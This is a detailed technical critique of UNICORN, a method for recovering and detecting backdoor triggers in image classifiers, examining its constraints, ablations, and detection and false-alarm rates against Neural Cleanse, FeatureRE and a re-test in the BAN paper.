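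In the earlier example, a pixel of value 100 is 100 below its pattern value of 200. The tenth root of 100 is 1.585, so $\phi$ gives $-1.585$, which a mask value of 0.022 shrinks to $-1.550$. Raising 1.550 to the tenth power gives a distance of 80, so the pixel value is 120, the same as with the blend. But on a 32 by 32 image the mask now has size 23, compared with 205 in pixel space, and a power smaller than 0.1 would make it smaller still. A small mask in pixel space means that a small change to the image is enough, but in a learned space it may only reflect the choice of units.

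But no choice of units can shrink the mask of a trigger that erases information. A greyscale image has one free number per pixel where a colour image has three. If $\phi$ is continuous in both directions and its list has as many entries as the image, the trigger has to overwrite two thirds of the entries completely to remove the other two numbers per pixel. UNICORN's search limits the mask to 10% of the entries by default. It can therefore only approximate a full greyscale filter, unless it uses a pair of networks that are not inverses in both directions.

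### If the conversion only has to work one way

UNICORN's definition allows the second option, since it requires only $\phi^{-1}(\phi(x)) = x$. The search likewise penalises the difference between $Q(P(x))$ and $x$ for clean images, but applies no such check to the lists that contain the trigger. This weaker requirement allows every trigger, including those the two-way version excludes.

To see this, choose any operation $T$ on images. Let $\phi$ copy the image and add one more entry, a flag with the value 0:

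$$\phi(x) = (x,\ 0)$$

The mask is 1 on the flag and 0 on the image, and the pattern value for the flag is 1. The map back, $\phi^{-1}$, looks at the flag to decide what to do:

$$\phi^{-1}(z,\ 0) = z, \qquad \phi^{-1}(z,\ 1) = T(z)$$

A clean image stays unchanged because $\phi^{-1}(\phi(x)) = \phi^{-1}(x, 0) = x$, so the definition's condition holds exactly. The trigger changes the flag from 0 to 1, which gives $F(x) = \phi^{-1}(x, 1) = T(x)$.

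For the one-column shift, $T$ moves the columns. The argument about 32 repetitions no longer applies, because converting the shifted image back into a list gives a flag of 0, not 1, so a second application shifts the image again. $T$ can be the contrast filter, WaNet's warp, or a generator that computes a new pattern for each image. The formula can also represent transformations that have nothing to do with a backdoor. For example, $T$ can replace every image with a picture of a frog, which any accurate classifier will label "frog".

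Neural networks are poor at abrupt switches, so it might seem unlikely that they could imitate this construction. But the switch can be gradual. If $s$ is the value of the flag, then

$$\phi^{-1}(z, s) = (1-s)\,z + s\,T(z)$$

gives the clean image at $s = 0$ and the triggered image at $s = 1$, with a smooth mixture in between. If $T$ is continuous, so is this map.

The extra entry is not a serious obstacle either. $P$ and $Q$ are identical U-Nets, which suggests that the learned representation has the same shape as the image and no spare entry for a flag. But each channel of a pixel in an ordinary image has only 256 possible values, so two values can be packed into one number, which frees an entry. For example, 173 and 20 combine to $256 \times 173 + 20 = 44{,}308$, from which $\phi^{-1}$ can recover both. Such exact packing would be difficult for a network, but it could instead use an existing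 entry as the flag and fill in the lost pixel value from the neighbouring pixels, with a small error.

The flag is an extreme case. In a less artificial one, $\phi$ splits each image into $T(x)$ and the difference $x - T(x)$, and $\phi^{-1}$ adds the two parts to recover $x$, as the definition requires. Overwriting the difference with zeros leaves $T(x)$. This also works for any $T$, but a limit on mask size would exclude it because it masks half the entries, whereas the flag masks only one.

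Both constructions show what the formula can represent, but not what gradient descent will find. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu et al., 2017) gives some relevant evidence from another pair of networks with a round-trip requirement. CycleGAN learns to translate back and forth between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps. Part of its training loss penalises any difference between a photograph and the version that comes back after translation to a map. The designers hoped this would make the networks represent the photograph's content in the map's features.

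A map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph, so a map alone would not contain enough information to rebuild the photograph. Chu and colleagues found that the trained network encoded the missing detail in the map as a faint, nearly invisible high-frequency signal, which the second network used to rebuild the photograph. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this signal as a full-resolution blueprint of the source image.

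CycleGAN's networks had to hide their signal because the training also required the intermediate image to look like a real map. UNICORN puts no such requirement on the output of $P$, so $Q$ can use whatever code $P$ produces. The CycleGAN result is good evidence that a round-trip requirement alone does not make two networks learn the conversion their designers intended, though it does not prove that UNICORN's networks learn anything like a flag.

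The flag also makes UNICORN less different from FeatureRE, which uses a single U-Net. If $P$ only copies the image and sets a flag, and $Q$ applies the whole trigger, UNICORN is searching through the same kind of function as FeatureRE. The mask and the pattern then give the defender no information about the trigger. Even for a yellow patch, the search could return a flag, with the yellow square stored in the weights of $Q$. To find out what the attacker did, the defender would have to compare $x$ and $F(x)$ directly, as with FeatureRE.

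Wang and colleagues acknowledge that inverting the trigger from the formula alone would produce "general transformations which are not specific to the injected backdoor", so they add constraints to the search. The flag satisfies two of them, because it returns every clean image exactly and its mask covers a single entry. The other two are the limit on how different $F(x)$ may look from $x$, and the disentanglement constraint, which requires the trigger's activations inside the model to force the target label whatever the other activations are. If the search finds the attacker's trigger and not just any change that produces the target label, it must be mostly because of these two constraints.

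## What keeps the search from inventing a trigger that is not there?

With four constraints, Wang and colleagues try to keep UNICORN's search from returning a change that no attacker planted. For a candidate target label $c$, they solve

$$\min_{P,\,Q,\,m,\,t,\,m'}\ \ell\big(c,\ f(F(x))\big), \qquad F(x) = Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|Q(P(x)) - x\| < \alpha,\quad \|m\| < \beta,\quad \mathrm{SSIM}(F(x),x) > \gamma,\quad \ell\big(c,\ g(A_c, A_b)\big) < \delta$$

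The constraints cover, in order, the reconstruction of clean images, the size of the mask, the similarity of $F(x)$ to $x$, and disentanglement. For disentanglement, a second mask $m'$ splits the suspect model's activations into the trigger's part, $A_c$, and the rest, $A_b$.

In UNICORN, $P$ and $Q$ are two ordinary U-Nets with the same architecture, and only the reconstruction penalty on clean images trains $Q$ to undo $P$. If $P$ were instead one of the existing networks in which every layer has an exact inverse, the search could run $P$ backwards in place of $Q$, and the conversion would be reversible by design.

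### One step of the search

The equations imply the following steps for one candidate label:

1. The search passes a clean image $x$ through $P$, overwrites part of the result using $m$ and $t$, and passes that through $Q$ to get $F(x)$.
2. It passes $x$ through $P$ and $Q$ again without the overwrite and measures how far the output is from $x$.
3. It runs the suspect model on $F(x)$ and records the loss for label $c$ and the activations in the feature layer.
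4. It runs the model on a different clean image $x'$ up to the feature layer, replaces the activations that $m'$ selects with those from $F(x)$, and runs the rest of the model on the mixture.
5. It adds the penalties to the loss and adjusts $P$, $Q$, $m$, $t$ and $m'$ together by gradient descent. The suspect model's own weights do not change.

The defender runs the whole search once for each label, as with Neural Cleanse.

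Wang and colleagues defend training two networks, two masks and a pattern at once, which might seem fragile, by pointing out that attackers already do something similar when they train a trigger generator and a victim model together. They also plot the five parts of the loss for one search, on a ResNet18 (a standard image classifier) with a backdoor triggered by the 1977 photo filter, and all five settle smoothly. That search reached a solution, but the curves would look the same if it had found a change unrelated to the backdoor.

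### Penalties that switch off

In practice the search minimises a single sum:

$$\ell\big(c, f(F(x))\big) + w_1\|Q(P(x)) - x\| + w_2\|m\| - w_3\,\mathrm{SSIM}(F(x), x) + w_4\,\mathcal{L}_{dis}$$

The default limits and weights are:

| Term | Constraint | Weight while the constraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | below 0.01 | $w_1 = 200$ |
| Mask size | below 10% of the transformed image | $w_2 = 10$ |
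| SSIM | above 0.85 | $w_3 = 10$ |
| Disentanglement loss | below 0.5 | $w_4 = 1$ |

Each weight drops to 0 once its constraint holds and returns to its full value if the constraint fails again. FeatureRE uses the same kind of rule. For example, a reconstruction error of 0.02 adds 4 to the loss, which is more than the classification loss of about 2.3 for a model that assigns equal probability to ten labels. An error of 0.009 adds nothing, so this term does not restrict $P$ and $Q$ until the error reaches 0.01 again.

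UNICORN treats each constraint as a limit, so it has no reason to shrink a mask that is already under 10%. Neural Cleanse instead makes the mask as small as it can and uses its size as the evidence of a backdoor. UNICORN leaves only the success rate to vary, so a defender has to judge its result by that rate.

### Reconstruction error

The reconstruction term does not rule out the flag construction, in which a switch makes $Q$ apply an arbitrary change $T$, because this construction returns every clean image exactly. It also requires $P$ to copy the image, which a U-Net can do easily through its shortcut connections.

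Let $z$ be the list that $Q$ receives after the overwrite. A second penalty, on the difference between $P(Q(z))$ and $z$, would block the flag, because $P$ always sets the switch back to 0. But it would also exclude real triggers, such as the contrast filter, that have no representation that works in both directions.

Another, simpler problem is that the limit on reconstruction error may be too loose. Wang and colleagues do not specify how they measure the error. If they use the mean squared error on pixel values between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels out of 255. The stripes of the SIG attack have strength 20, which typically changes a pixel by about 14 levels, so $Q(P(x))$ could add the complete stripes to every image while the mask stays empty. If they use the mean absolute difference, the limit is about 2.6 levels. That rules out the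 stripes but still allows rounding to 5 bits without dithering, which has an average error of about 2 levels.

In either case $F$ would still be a working copy of the trigger, but the mask and pattern would give the defender no information. The search could prevent this by running the suspect model on $Q(P(x))$ and penalising a wrong label, but the loss has no such term.

Wang and colleagues tested how much each limit matters on a CIFAR-10 model with the EfficientNetB0 architecture. They compared the feature-layer activations from the reconstructed trigger with those from the real one using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Raising the reconstruction limit tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, lowered the similarity by only 0.04 to 0.08 across four attacks.

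### Mask size

The flag's single entry is 0.03% of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so it fits under any practical mask limit. The measured similarities still give some evidence about whether the search finds flags. The columns are the mask limits, and Wang and colleagues used the same EfficientNetB0 setting:

| Trigger | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
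| 6 by 6 patch | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 9 by 9 patch | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 1977 filter | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| WaNet | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| BppAttack | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The similarity falls by a third to a half when the limit is tightened from 10% to 1%. A tighter limit would hardly matter if the search had settled on flags, so the search probably uses a substantial part of its mask.

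The pixel-space account also fails to predict the results for patches. A 3 by 3 patch covers 0.9% of the image, so it would fit under the 1% limit with $\phi$ as the identity, while a 9 by 9 patch covers 7.9%. Yet both need the 10% limit. Either the search finds some other representation for the patch, or a tight limit makes the optimisation harder because the mask penalty then dominates most steps. The similarities are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Inspecting the learned masks would help, for instance to see whether the mask for a yellow square covers a corner of the transformed image or something unrelated.

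With a 20% mask, the similarity drops for every trigger except the largest patch. A larger mask gives the search more ways to force the label, and apparently more of them differ from the attacker's.

### Similarity of the images

The SSIM term limits which transformations can lead to a flag, because it constrains $T$ itself. A $T$ that replaced every picture with a frog would produce images with very low SSIM to the originals. When Wang and colleagues removed the term, the main content of the images became hard to recognize. They show example images but do not report how the success rate changed.

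But SSIM depends only on the two images, not on how $P$ and $Q$ produced the change. A flag whose $T$ is a faint pattern passes, and so does a small adversarial perturbation that a person would hardly notice.

The limit can also be too strict for a real trigger. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 lowered the similarity of activations for all four attacks. The 1977 filter had the largest drop, from 0.73 to 0.60, probably because it recolours the whole picture and so is the hardest to keep that close to the original. Loosening the limit to 0.65 also lowered the similarity, by 0.06 to 0.13 compared with the default.

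For every attack, the defaults for all four limits give the best similarity in these tests or come within 0.01 of it, as one would expect if Wang and colleagues chose them from experiments like these. A defender could not choose limits this way for a suspect model, because computing the similarity requires the attacker's real trigger.

### Forcing the label from a few activations

The disentanglement constraint and FeatureRE's hyperplane are both based on the idea that a few activations carry the backdoor and force the target label regardless of the other activations. Wang and colleagues infer this from the model's high accuracy on clean images and its high attack success rate.

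A high attack success rate does not prove that a backdoor's features are disentangled from the ordinary ones, because it concerns only the combinations of activations that triggered images produce. A trigger could succeed partly by weakening the activations that support the true label, and it would then fail if they returned to full strength. Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor to evade FeatureRE by making its features interact with the ordinary ones, and it still worked on most images. The claim that networks usually learn disentangled backdoors therefore needs its own evidence.

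To turn the claim into a loss, they split the model at the feature layer into $h$ and $g$, as in FeatureRE, and define

$$A_c = m'\odot h(F(x)), \qquad A_b = (1-m')\odot h(x'), \qquad x' \ne x$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{dis} = \ell\big(c,\ g(A_c, A_b)\big) + \|m'\|$$

The mask $m'$ keeps some activations of the triggered image, and the rest come from a randomly chosen clean image $x'$. The last part of the model, $g$, then runs on the combination, and the loss is low only if $g$ outputs label $c$. In the invented three-neuron example, the triggered image had features $(2, 6, 4.0)$ and the second clean image had $(5, 1, 0.1)$. If $m'$ keeps only the third neuron's activation, the mixture is $(5, 1, 4.0)$, and $g$ must assign it to the target label for the loss to be low.

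Wang and colleagues write the constraint as $A_c \perp A_b$, using the symbol for perpendicular vectors. Any two vectors made this way are perpendicular if $m'$ contains only 0s and 1s, because no neuron is non-zero in both. The loss tests a stronger condition, that changing one part leaves the label unchanged.

The constraint holds when the classification part of $\mathcal{L}_{dis}$ is below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability above about 61% for the target label. Raising that limit to 1 changed the similarity of activations by no more than 0.02. With a limit of 5, the penalty applies only when the target label gets less than 0.7% probability, which is close to having no constraint. This lowered the similarity from 0.88 to 0.62 for the patch and from 0.72 to 0.50 for the 1977 filter.

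If $m'$ were all 1s, $A_c$ would be the complete activations of the triggered image, and $\mathcal{L}_{dis}$ would repeat the ordinary classification loss and add no constraint. Wang and colleagues therefore limit $m'$ to 10% of the feature layer by default. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the same weakness in a rival method, BTI-DBF, which uses a mask to select the activations that support correct labels. They argue that this mask fills with 1s because BTI-DBF does not penalize its size. Adding a size penalty fixed the method in their tests.

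In Wang and colleagues' theory, the backdoor's part of the activations is a direction in the feature layer, which could involve every neuron a little, whereas $m'$ selects whole neurons. If a trigger spread its effect evenly over the layer, a 10% mask would capture only a tenth of it. In the theory, the trigger also produces nearly the same values on every image, but the loss lets $A_c$ differ between images as long as it forces the label. FeatureRE does cap this variation in the masked activations.

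The equations are also inconsistent. The definition of $\mathcal{L}_{dis}$ takes the remaining activations from a different image, while the full optimisation problem takes them from the clean version of the same image. The text describes randomly selecting different images, so the code probably does that. The difference matters because the optimisation could tailor a trigger's masked activations to the image they came from, but not to an unknown one.

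The disentanglement constraint does not stop the flag either. It depends on $P$ and $Q$ only through the finished image $F(x)$, so it cannot distinguish a change made by a mask and a pattern from the same change made by a switch and the weights of $Q$. It can exclude a $T$ whose effect is not concentrated in a few activations. So none of the five terms keeps the search from storing the attacker's trigger inside $Q$, but this constraint could keep it from storing something else there.

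### Do backdoored models behave this way?

Wang and colleagues tested the claim on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch backdoor. They separated the activations into the two parts, replaced the picture's part using 100 randomly chosen clean images, and ran the rest of the model. The model output the target label 95.32% of the time.

The test covers one architecture and the simplest trigger. The paper reports no equivalent test for a filter, a warp or quantisation. It also reports no control to check whether the masked activations of a genuine frog photograph make the model output "frog" after the same replacement. If they did, the property would belong to classes in general and not to backdoors. This is plausible in a ten-class model, since 10% of the layer is an equal share for each class.

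Earlier work by other researchers on ABS, which Wang and colleagues cite, offers some support because it traced backdoors to a small number of neurons. ABS picks out the suspect neurons before its search, whereas UNICORN learns which neurons to use while it learns the trigger.

Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that feature-based searches, including UNICORN, rely too heavily on backdoor features that stand out from ordinary ones, and that simple patches may not produce such features. Their main example is BTI-DBF, which may miss patch backdoors. UNICORN's own results are evidence against the claim about patches, at least for its default patch, which had the highest similarity of the four attacks.

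Wang and colleagues also considered using another known symptom of a backdoor, the short path that a trigger's signal takes through the network's neurons. Extracting that path from a ResNet18 took 373 seconds, while computing the disentanglement loss took 0.36 seconds. They rejected this option because a search would have to repeat the extraction at every step.

### What happens without the constraint

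The main ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, compares UNICORN with and without the disentanglement constraint on CIFAR-10 models with the EfficientNetB0 architecture. The figures are ASR-Inv, the success rate on unseen images:

| Trigger | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.08% | 98.95% |
| Blend | 64.64% | 97.89% |
| SIG stripes | 68.78% | 95.99% |
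| 1977 filter | 63.20% | 92.42% |
| Kelvin filter | 55.42% | 95.54% |
| Moon filter | 70.50% | 91.41% |
| WaNet | 58.82% | 85.93% |
| BppAttack | 70.54% | 95.89% |

Wang and colleagues report averages of 94.25% with the constraint and 64.56% without it. The eight figures in the "without" column average 65.0%, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion. The constraint adds at least 20 points for every trigger, and 40 for the Kelvin filter.

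One reconstructed trigger can have a higher success rate than another but match its attacker's trigger less closely. On the same architecture, the reconstructed BppAttack trigger works on 95.89% of new images, and its activations have a similarity of 0.69 to the real trigger's. The reconstructed WaNet trigger works on 85.93% of new images, with a similarity of 0.80.

The constraint helps much less when the search cannot express the trigger. Wang and colleagues added the constraint to Neural Cleanse and tested the combination on ResNet18 models with a 1977-filter backdoor. The success rate rose from 63.63% to 70.35%, whereas UNICORN reached 96.54% on the same filter and architecture. Detection accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55.0%, which is one more model classified correctly if they used the same 40 models as in their other detection tests.

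The search seems to need both the learned transformation and the constraint. With the transformation but without the constraint, it scored 63.20% on the 1977 filter, almost the same as plain Neural Cleanse, although the two results come from different architectures.

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced BTI-DBF, reports an ablation with a similar result. BTI-DBF first separates the activations that the model needs for correct labels from the rest, then trains one network to change only the rest. Over 50 trials per attack, this identified the target label 98% to 100% of the time. Without the separation, when the network could change any activation, the rate was between 22% and 68%. These rates measure whether the method finds the right label, not whether its trigger works on new images,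 and BTI-DBF differs from UNICORN in other ways. Still, both experiments show that a free network finds the backdoor much more reliably when the search treats the backdoor's activations separately.

### Why a constraint improves success on new images

Adding a constraint can only make it harder to fit the images used in the search, but the gain of nearly 30 points is on images the search did not see. Wang and colleagues do not explain this gain. The most likely explanation is overfitting, because without the constraint, $P$ and $Q$ can learn changes that work on the defender's 100 images but fail on others.

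A hypothetical example shows how the constraint would keep the search from inventing a trigger. In a ResNet18, $g$ averages each channel of the feature layer over the image and applies one linear layer, so each activation adds its own contribution to a label's score. In a clean photograph of a dog, the score for "frog" minus the score for "dog" gets $-4$ from the picture's activations and 0 from the masked ones, so the model outputs "dog".

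The attacker's trigger leaves the picture's contribution at $-4$ and raises the masked activations' contribution to $+7$. The total is $+3$, so the model outputs "frog". A change tailored to this photograph might instead weaken the dog features, so that they contribute only $-1$, and raise the masked activations' contribution to $+2$. The total is then $+1$, which also gives "frog". Both solutions satisfy the ordinary classification loss.

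The disentanglement loss then combines the masked activations with those of a different dog photograph, which contribute $-5$. The attacker's trigger now scores $+2$ and still gives "frog". The tailored change scores $-3$ and gives "dog", so it incurs a large penalty. To work on a new photograph, the attacker's trigger only has to add its $+7$, while the tailored change would have to find and weaken a new set of dog features, which a network fitted to 100 images may not be able to do.

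Mixing also gives the search more examples, since 100 images can form 9,900 ordered pairs of a triggered image and a different clean one. But these pairs vary only the input to $g$. $F$ still learns from 100 images, and the constraint cannot guarantee that $F$ will raise the masked activations on a new image.

The patch results fit the overfitting explanation. UNICORN's formula can represent every trigger that Neural Cleanse can, yet without the constraint it reached only 68.08% on patch backdoors, while Neural Cleanse reached 92.40% on patches in a ResNet18. The two figures come from different architectures, but the large gap suggests that the extra freedom hurt UNICORN's results. Neural Cleanse uses one mask and one pattern for all images, so it cannot tailor its change to each image.

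The effect of the number of clean images also fits. The similarity between the reconstructed patch's activations and the real trigger's was 0.70 with two images per class, 0.88 with five, and 0.89 with fifty. The 1977 filter needed ten per class to reach its plateau of 0.72. All of these searches used the constraint, so it reduces the need for clean images but does not remove it.

The number of images a search needs depends on the method as well as the trigger. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, point out that researchers have rarely studied how many are needed. They recover working triggers from a single image after converting the suspect model into a smoothed classifier, which labels an image by combining the model's predictions on many noisy copies of it.

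The constraint may instead help the optimisation itself. The added loss gives gradient descent a second, shorter route to the target label, through only the last part of the model. Without it, the search may fail to find a good trigger even for the images it searches on. A success rate near 100% on those images without the constraint would mean the search overfitted, and a rate near 65% would mean it never found a good trigger. Wang and colleagues report only the rate on unseen images.

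### Clean models

The main ablation measures success rates only on backdoored models, so it shows that the constraint helps the search find a real trigger, but not that it stops the search from inventing one in a clean model. The Neural Cleanse experiment includes clean models in its detection accuracy, but its search could not represent the filter.

The disentanglement constraint might not help much to prevent false detections. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, note that backdoors can exist without an attacker, like the antler patterns that ABS found in clean CIFAR-10 models. A natural backdoor could well concentrate its effect in a few activations and so satisfy the constraint as easily as a planted trigger. One could test this by running UNICORN on clean models with and without the constraint and counting the labels for which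 the reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 90% of new images, the level at which UNICORN declares a model backdoored.

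## How often does the search recover triggers and identify backdoored models?

A trigger search can succeed in three ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. The reconstructed trigger may work on new images, it may resemble the trigger the attacker planted, and the search may distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, which is usually what someone who has downloaded a model wants to know. For example, a search that found a working trigger in every model, including clean ones, would not help identify the backdoored ones.

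### Does the reconstructed trigger work?

Wang and colleagues planted eight kinds of trigger in eight network architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Two architectures appear in both groups, so there are nine in all. Each search had ten clean images per class. The averages below cover the eleven networks:

| Trigger | Average ASR-Inv | Lowest ASR-Inv |
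|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.7% | 92.45% (DenseNet169, ImageNet) |
| Blend | 95.7% | 87.75% (DenseNet169, ImageNet) |
| SIG stripes | 95.7% | 85.50% (DenseNet169, ImageNet) |
| 1977 filter | 96.3% | 92.42% (EfficientNetB0) |
| Kelvin filter | 97.0% | 93.59% (InceptionV3) |
| Moon filter | 96.3% | 91.41% (EfficientNetB0) |
| WaNet | 95.6% | 84.45% (Wide-ResNet34) |
| BppAttack | 93.9% | 82.29% (MobileNetV2) |

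UNICORN reports an overall average success rate of 95.60% for reconstructed triggers, calculated as the mean of the averages for the four spaces (pixel, signal, feature and numerical). The mean of all 88 individual success rates is 96.0%. The planted triggers all succeeded more than 95% of the time, so most reconstructed triggers have success rates within a few percentage points of the originals.

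Five of the 88 figures are below 90%, the threshold in UNICORN's detection rule: the four in the right-hand column, and WaNet on EfficientNetB0 at 85.93%. In these five cases the search found a trigger that works on more than 80% of images, but the rule would still classify the model as clean unless the search on a wrong label happened to exceed 90%. The low figures follow no obvious pattern. For example, MobileNetV2 has the lowest figure for BppAttack but 98.75% for WaNet. Wang and colleagues do not state whether each figure comes from one model or several, so some of the variation may be due to chance in a single search.

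They also compared UNICORN with Neural Cleanse and three earlier methods that build on it, using ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. K-arm devotes most of its computation to the labels that look most promising. TABOR adds penalties for reconstructions that are too large or that surround the real trigger with noise. The topological method favours triggers made of few connected pieces.

| Trigger | Four earlier methods | UNICORN |
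|---|---|---|
| Patch, blend and SIG | 87–95% | 99.2–99.7% |
| Three photo filters | 64–74% | 94.6–97.5% |
| WaNet | 62–65% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 49–60% | 99.33% |

The earlier methods search for fixed pixel patterns, which cannot reproduce filters or warps, yet the patterns they found for these triggers still worked on about two thirds of new images. UNICORN without its disentanglement constraint averaged about the same. On a ten-class problem, a success rate of 60% to 70% therefore seems to be roughly what a search achieves when it finds something other than the attacker's trigger. UNICORN averaged 98% on this architecture, against 73% to 75% for the earlier methods, which is a more impressive result when measured from 60% to 70% than from zero.

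The comparison omits ABS and FeatureRE, the two earlier methods that could represent a filter. Omitting FeatureRE is odder, since Wang and colleagues had developed it themselves. The methods that UNICORN outperforms here cannot represent five of the eight triggers.

In a last test, Wang and colleagues searched for a backdoor in an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of features. In self-supervised learning, a developer trains an encoder on unlabelled images, and other people then build classifiers on top of it. The BadEncoder attack plants a backdoor in the encoder, which the later classifiers inherit. An encoder has no labels to search over, so Wang and colleagues took one reference image from the target class and searched for a trigger that gives other images similar features to it. They then trained classifiers on another dataset and applied the reconstructed triggers. The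 success rates were 99.92% for "airplane" (98.92% with the planted trigger), 99.75% for "truck" (99.81%) and 91.35% for "horse" (94.88%).

UNICORN's encoder test is easier than it looks, because the trigger was a white square and the search started from the classes the attacker had targeted. A defender who did not know those classes would have to guess which ones a future classifier might use. The experiment shows that the search can run on an encoder, but it does not test whether UNICORN can tell a backdoored encoder from a clean one.

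### Does it resemble the planted trigger?

The evidence on how closely the reconstructed triggers resemble the originals is mostly visual. Wang and colleagues show one set of example images, from a VGG16 model trained on ImageNet. The reconstructed patch is yellow and sits in the upper right corner, like the original. The reconstructed filter, warp and quantisation triggers change the whole image, as the originals do, but don't match them exactly. In the encoder test, the reconstructed square also appears in the right corner.

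Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the backdoors themselves. A network trained on one trigger usually also responds to similar ones, so the search can stop at any of them. They found the pixel-space backdoors more exact than the others.

The paper does not measure how similar the planted and reconstructed triggers look. The closest measure is the cosine similarity of the activations they produce, which ranges from 0.69 for BppAttack to 0.88 for the patch at the default settings, but this compares the triggers' effects inside the model, not their appearance. The comparison also lacks a control, such as the similarity between the real trigger's activations and those of ordinary photographs of the target class. A score of 0.69 would be good evidence of recovery if such photographs scored 0.2, but poor evidence if they scored 0.6.

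How closely a recovered trigger must resemble the real one depends on the defender's goal. A rough likeness may be enough to retrain the model to ignore the trigger. For example, retraining on ABS's filters removed a warp backdoor. Finding stored images that an attacker has tampered with requires something close to the real trigger.

### UNICORN's own detection test

For the third question, Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 for each of three attacks, and applied the 90% rule. The table gives the number of models, out of 20, that each method flagged:

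| Method | Patch | 1977 filter | WaNet | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Topological | 18 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

UNICORN's accuracy was 95.0% on patches, 97.5% on the filter and 92.5% on the warp. It was far more accurate than the others on the filter and the warp.

A method can identify backdoored models accurately even if its reconstructed triggers are less effective. K-arm's reconstructed patches had the lowest ASR-Inv of the five methods, 89.47%, but it classified all 40 models correctly in the patch test, while UNICORN misclassified two models with patches that worked on 99.61% of images. K-arm can work with a weaker trigger because it compares labels with each other, as Neural Cleanse does, so a planted patch only has to stand out from the patches found for other labels.

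Each method's number of false alarms is the same for all three attacks, which suggests that Wang and colleagues reused one set of 20 clean models. If so, UNICORN raised one false alarm in 20 models, not three in 60, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its true false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

That range makes a large difference to a defender. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models carry a backdoor and the search catches 95% of them, as it did in this test (57 of 60). At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten flagged models would be backdoored, compared with one in six at 5% and one in 27 at 25%.

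The detection test also used models that were favourable to the search. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had the highest average ASR-Inv of the eleven networks, 98.3%, and none of the five figures below 90% came from it. CIFAR-10 also has only ten labels, and because the 90% rule flags a model if any label passes, each extra label adds another chance of a false alarm. If each label of a clean model had a 0.5% chance of passing, independently of the others, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of clean ten-class models and about 63% of clean 200-class models. The real chances are unknown, because Wang and colleagues ran the detection test only on CIFAR-10 and do not report the search's success rates on clean models.

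### The re-test in the BAN paper

Xu, Liu and colleagues ran UNICORN as a comparison for their own detector, BAN, which looks for backdoors by adding noise to a model's weights. They trained 20 models for each combination of three architectures and six conditions, all on CIFAR-10. One of the conditions was no attack. The table gives the number flagged out of 20 for UNICORN and for Neural Cleanse (NC):

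| Models | UNICORN, ResNet18 | UNICORN, VGG16 | UNICORN, DenseNet121 | NC, ResNet18 | NC, VGG16 | NC, DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 18 | 16 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Blend | 19 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| WaNet | 20 | 18 | 17 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Input-aware | 11 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BppAttack | 17 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

On backdoored models, the re-test supports much of the original claim. UNICORN flagged 55 of 60 models with warp triggers, compared with 34 for Neural Cleanse. UNICORN also flagged 44 of 60 models with the input-aware trigger, which Wang and colleagues had not tested. Neural Cleanse flagged none of them. On patches and blends, UNICORN flagged one to three fewer models than Neural Cleanse with each of the three architectures.

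In the re-test, UNICORN wrongly flagged 20 of 60 clean models as backdoored, or 33%, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 47%. On ResNet18, the only architecture that both papers used for detection, it flagged six of 20 clean models in the re-test and one of 20 in the original. Both ResNet18 results are compatible with a shared true rate of, for example, 15%, but the pooled 33% is well above the original 5%.

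A detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. UNICORN flagged eight of the 20 DenseNet121 models with a BppAttack backdoor (40%), but it also flagged eight of the 20 clean DenseNet121 models, so its results did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones for that combination. The evidence is also weak for the input-aware trigger on ResNet18, where it flagged 11 backdoored models and six clean ones.

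Xu and colleagues average each method's accuracy over the 18 cells, which gives 78.61% for UNICORN, 72.5% for FeatureRE and 60.56% for Neural Cleanse. This average favours methods that flag many models as backdoored, because 15 of the 18 cells contain only backdoored models. A detector that flagged every model would score 83.3%, higher than all three methods.

Keeping the two kinds of model apart gives a different ranking:

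| Method | Backdoored models flagged (of 300) | Clean models flagged (of 60) | Mean of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 158 | 0 | 76.3% |
| FeatureRE | 211 | 10 | 76.8% |
| UNICORN | 243 | 20 | 73.8% |

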